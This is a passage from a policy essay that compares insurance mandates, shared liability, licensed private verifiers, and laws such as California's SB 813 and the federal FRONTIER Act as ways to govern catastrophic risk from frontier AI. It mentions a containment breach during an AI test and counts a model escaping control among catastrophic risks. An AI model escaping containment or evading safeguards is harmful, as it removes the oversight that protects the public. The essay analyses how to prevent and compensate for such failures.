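Developers also share a reputation. Trout compares a serious AI accident to Three Mile Island, which set back the whole nuclear industry. If a breach led Congress to restrict the training of new models, developers with better containment would suffer too. Trout adds that developers see the race for market share as a matter of survival, which gives them a strong reason not to delay for safety.

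Hugging Face had no part in the test, so its losses were third-party harm. OpenAI pays for them only if a court orders it to or it gives in to public opinion.

Suppose a containment system costs $40 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm. Of that harm, $10 million would fall on the developer, $20 million on its rivals through the industry's reputation, and $70 million on outsiders. The developer would not buy the system alone, and even if all the developers shared the cost, they would spend $40 million to save $30 million. Developers that cooperated as the nuclear operators do could fund shared research and protect the industry's reputation, but they would still neglect harm to outsiders unless the law made them pay for it.

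### Regulatory markets and private governance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private regulators to oversee AI developers. Governments would set the required safety outcomes, and developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes.

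Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes voluntary certification. A developer certified by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. According to Weil, Ball likens the arrangement to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

Supporters of both plans argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Fathom (2026) proposes competing verifiers who can improve their methods as the technology changes. The government would revoke the licences of verifiers whose work proves inadequate.

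Protection from lawsuits would attract developers to a voluntary scheme, but it could also weaken their incentive to do more than certification requires. Suppose certification requires ten tests, and an eleventh would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of expected claims. A developer liable for those claims will run the eleventh test, but a developer protected by its certificate has no financial reason to.

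### State laws

Connecticut has gone furthest towards licensing verifiers, according to Weil. A law passed in spring 2026 set up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea.

California's governor approved SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the legislature's record, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but it was still before the Assembly, having passed the Senate in January by 31 votes to 7, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026).

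Weil was right, though, that the liability protection he criticised did not become law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

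SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. A verifier may charge a reasonable market rate to the developer it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. This rule prevents a developer from paying extra for a pass but does not prevent it from hiring a different verifier the next year.

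A companion law, AB 1405, covers audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. From January 2029, auditors must register with the state before selling or conducting these audits. Registered auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their independence, or seek a job with the audited company during the audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft would also have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later has an incentive to be lenient.

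Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal proposal appeared in June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The federal proposal could override much of SB 315.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Unlike California's law, it would require the largest developers to use licensed verifiers. The requirement would cover companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

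Under the bill, developers above a lower threshold would hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own published safety plans. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether those plans were good enough, because a developer can fully comply with a weak plan.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious unlawful act without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. This is harder than testing whether an appliance catches fire, partly because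 the people who benefit may not be the people in danger.

The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit this conflict, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The verifier must also report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not suppress or soften a bad report before officials saw it. The verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

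The threat of losing its licence may not deter a verifier from being lenient where accidents are rare. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from one developer and has a licence worth $200 million. If approving a weak safeguard adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that costs the verifier its licence, the expected cost is $200,000 a year. Losing the developer's business would cost 50 times as much. The government could strengthen the threat by catching lenient verifiers before a disaster, but it would need enough experts to check their work.

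The bill gives little detail about where those experts would come from. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the official who would write the rules and license the verifiers.

Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix problems earlier. The bill would also bar states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

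A top OpenAI executive backs the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that the bill was still in committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Weil agrees with the supporters of licensed verifiers that private experts should assess frontier models, but thinks an insurer should employ them. His argument has five premises:

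1. A verifier that depends on developers for its income will tend to be lenient.
2. A government able to catch lenient verifiers would have much less need of them in the first place.
3. Customers will not demand enough rigour, because much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on other people.
4. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk and loses the client if it overestimates it, so it has reason to be accurate.
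5. Developers will not voluntarily insure against harms too large for them to pay for, so the law has to require the cover.

The failed credit ratings support Weil's worry about leniency, but kosher certification shows that certifiers paid by manufacturers can be reliable if strict customers check their work. Frontier AI has some outside critics in a similar role, such as METR, but they depend on developers for much of their information.

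His claim about government is too strong. Checking a verifier's work usually takes fewer people than doing it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, for example, oversees around twenty electrical laboratories without running every test itself. But those laboratories test to detailed written standards, and nobody has comparable standards for frontier models.

Weil supports his case with the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL). He argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when it made mistakes. He thinks manufacturers can safely pay for its tests today because the people who buy electrical goods are usually the ones those goods might hurt, so buyers want rigorous tests.

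The first part of this account fits UL's early history fairly well, but the second overstates the role of shoppers. They bought unlisted electric irons for years, and much of the demand for UL's label came from insurers, city inspectors and large retailers. Correcting this supports Weil's main argument, since it suggests that even buyers who were themselves at risk did not demand enough testing.

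The fire insurers behind UL paid when a building burned, whoever was at fault, whereas the liability insurers in Weil's plan could also save money by contesting claims. Weil does not discuss this difference. Trout finds that insurance would work best alongside liability rules under which victims need not prove fault or one company bears all the liability for an accident. Nuclear operators already work under rules of this kind.

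Weil says that the government's job would be relatively simple, because it would set the minimum cover and apply ordinary solvency and conduct rules while insurers decided which precautions to require. But ordinary solvency rules are too weak for an insurer that covers a single very rare catastrophe. The government would have to require much more capital than usual, and it would need a rough estimate of the possible damage to set the minimum cover.

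Weil also concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

He defends insurance for smaller losses partly because the same precautions can also prevent larger ones. The Hugging Face breach involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also contribute to far worse accidents. An insurer that demanded better containment to avoid paying for the next breach would reduce both risks. This works less well for dangers that don't cause smaller losses first. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might lead to no claims until the first attack.

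### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout's employer, AIUC, could benefit from wider use of AI insurance, though he says that the company did not fund his study.

He prefers a law that applies only to a few major developers and to the catastrophic harms that ordinary policies exclude, rather than a general requirement for AI companies to carry insurance. He argues that customers and courts already give developers more reason to prevent everyday product failures than catastrophic ones.

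Trout would also forbid developers to rely on a pure captive insurer, which is owned by the company it insures. A captive moves money within the company and brings in no outsider with a reason to inspect. He would prefer one specialised insurer for all the developers, ideally a mutual they owned. Its members would pay for one another's accidents, and with no competitors, the mutual would not lose clients after helping them become safer. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the law could make existing insurers share the risk in a pool, as nuclear insurers do voluntarily.

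Suppose five developers each need $2 billion of cover, and each has a 1-in-100 chance a year of an accident that uses all of it. If the accidents are unrelated, $2 billion of capital could back all five policies, because the chance of two accidents in one year is only about 0.1 percent. If investors want an 8 percent return, each developer pays a premium of $52 million, made up of $32 million for the return on capital and $20 million for its expected loss. Halving its risk would save a developer $10 million, or 19 percent of the premium.

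That is a much larger discount than a nuclear operator could expect, but it is small for these companies. The biggest developers under the FRONTIER Act spend an average of more than $3 billion a year on AI, and $10 million is about 0.3 percent of that. As with nuclear plants, the insurer would probably have more influence through its conditions for cover than through discounts, because a developer legally required to have insurance could not operate without it.

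The sum also changes if the developers share a weakness. If all five used the same faulty containment software, one attack might cause five claims, and the mutual would need $10 billion. Each developer's premium would then rise from $52 million to $180 million.

Members of a mutual could also use it to suppress competition, because they would see one another's safety problems and set the conditions on which a newcomer could get cover. The boiler and conduit disputes show how established firms can present a commercial objection as a safety rule. The mutual would need an independent appeals process and probably a government official on its board.

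### Can insurers judge a frontier developer?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI risk well or have the expertise to reduce it. Their 2025 article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draws on the failings they found in cyber insurance.

Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell cover, not the exact chance of a catastrophe. To set that price, it could start with the computing power used to train a model, the model's safety test results and how widely the developer plans to deploy it. It would charge more where it could not tell how dangerous a model was. A developer could then lower its premium by letting outsiders test its models more thoroughly. Like Jaffee, Weil points to satellites, which insurers covered before they had any record of losses.

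Cyber insurance seems a closer comparison for frontier AI than satellite insurance, because attackers adapt to the defences of AI and computer systems but not to a rocket. But Trout's plan would remove one cause of the cyber insurers' failure, because a sole insurer could carry out a long inspection without losing the client to a rival with a shorter form. The developer's lawyers might still keep the causes of an accident secret, so the law would have to give the insurer access to that information.

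Another objection is that nobody may be willing to sell enough cover. American nuclear insurers have nearly seventy years of experience and far better data than exist for AI, yet they offer no more than $500 million per site. A $2 billion requirement would be four times as much, for a less familiar risk. A mutual could raise some of the money from its members, but the developers would then largely be insuring themselves.

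Cover of $2 billion also raises a problem of moral hazard, because the largest developers could pay that much themselves. The cover would do more good if it began only after the developer had paid, say, the first $5 billion. But an insurer would see few or no claims that large, so it would have even less evidence for setting a price.

Frontier models also change quickly, so a yearly policy could be out of date within weeks. Weil proposes that policies cover the developer's whole operation, with a new assessment whenever the developer starts a major training run, releases a model for anyone to download or finds unexpected capabilities. Small updates would not require one.

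The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so an insurer that reassessed models only on release would have acted too late. Weil's rule about new training runs would help, but it would also let the insurer delay a run, which developers racing for market share would resent. Weil accepts that some developers might have to slow down because they could not afford their premiums, and thinks this would show the system working.

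The last objection is that legislators may see less need for public rules if they believe insurers are taking care of AI safety, and that insurers may lobby to keep it that way. Trout lists and rejects both worries. The older cases partly support him, because boiler insurers and public inspectors worked under the same codes, and the nuclear operators' own inspectors were most effective when the regulator could close a plant.

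But legislators can also crowd out public regulation by statute. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, yet it relies on verifiers who do not yet exist. An insurance requirement would be safer if it left existing public powers in place until insurers had shown that they could replace them.

### Losses that no insurer can pay

Weil notes that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. He suggests three ways to deal with losses that insurance cannot cover: making developers share them, punishing near misses, and having the government pay part.

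Benjamin Gil Friedman set out shared residual liability in a 2025 paper. Every frontier developer would owe a share of the damage that the responsible developer cannot pay. Weil compares it to nuclear operators' retrospective premiums. The table assumes five developers, each with $2 billion of insurance and another $100 billion that a court could collect.

| Damage | Insurer pays | Responsible developer pays | Four others pay | Left over |
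|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $300 billion | $2 billion | $100 billion | $198 billion | 0 |
| $16 trillion | $2 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion | $15.5 trillion |

Without shared liability, victims of a $300 billion accident would recover about a third of their losses. With it they would recover substantially more, but in a $16 trillion accident it would cover only about 3 percent of the losses.

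Shared liability does even less to make a developer run its own operations safely. Suppose each developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing the $16 trillion accident. Halving one developer's risk would prevent an expected $8 billion of damage a year but save that developer only $50 million, because it would lose its $100 billion in an accident with or without shared liability. Under shared liability, its four rivals would also save $200 million between them, so they would have good reason to inspect it and could help pay for its precautions. But a new developer with little money could join the race, endanger the rest and contribute almost nothing after an accident.

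Punitive damages are money that a court awards to punish a defendant, on top of compensation for the harm. Weil wants courts to award them when a developer causes limited harm but comes close to causing a catastrophe. The award would reflect how large the catastrophe would have been and how likely it was. A catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, but a near miss would not, so courts could still make it pay for the risk.

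If a court decided that a breach had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $16 trillion of damage, the award would be $16 billion. At 1 in 100,000, it would be $160 million. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that factor of 100 about an incident like the Hugging Face breach. At 1 in 100, the award would be $160 billion, more than the developer in the example could pay.

If courts caught every near miss and judged the odds correctly, the awards would on average equal the expected damage, and developers would have the right incentive to prevent it. In practice they would also have a strong incentive to hide near misses. OpenAI might have published much less about its agents if the report could have supported a claim for $16 billion. Compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and heavy penalties for concealment would therefore have to come first. Near-miss damages also cannot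 help if the catastrophe is the first serious incident.

A public backstop could pay victims more than all the developers together. Weil mentions the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act as a model. Its $100 billion annual limit would cover less than 1 percent of a $16 trillion loss, but Congress could set a higher one for AI. The backstop would not make developers more careful unless they paid for it according to their risk. If the government covered the remaining $15.5 trillion in the table, a fair charge would be $15.5 billion a year for a developer with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the loss, but $15.5 million for one with a 1-in-a-million chance. Officials would need to know which probability was closer to the truth, a problem that private insurers cannot solve.

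Weil also accepts that some catastrophes would leave no working courts to award damages. Liability can't deter developers from risking those, so the government would need the power to stop a dangerous training run or release before anyone was hurt. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give it that power, but only once the Commerce Secretary found that a catastrophic risk was present or impending. That finding might come too late if a model gave no warning signs.
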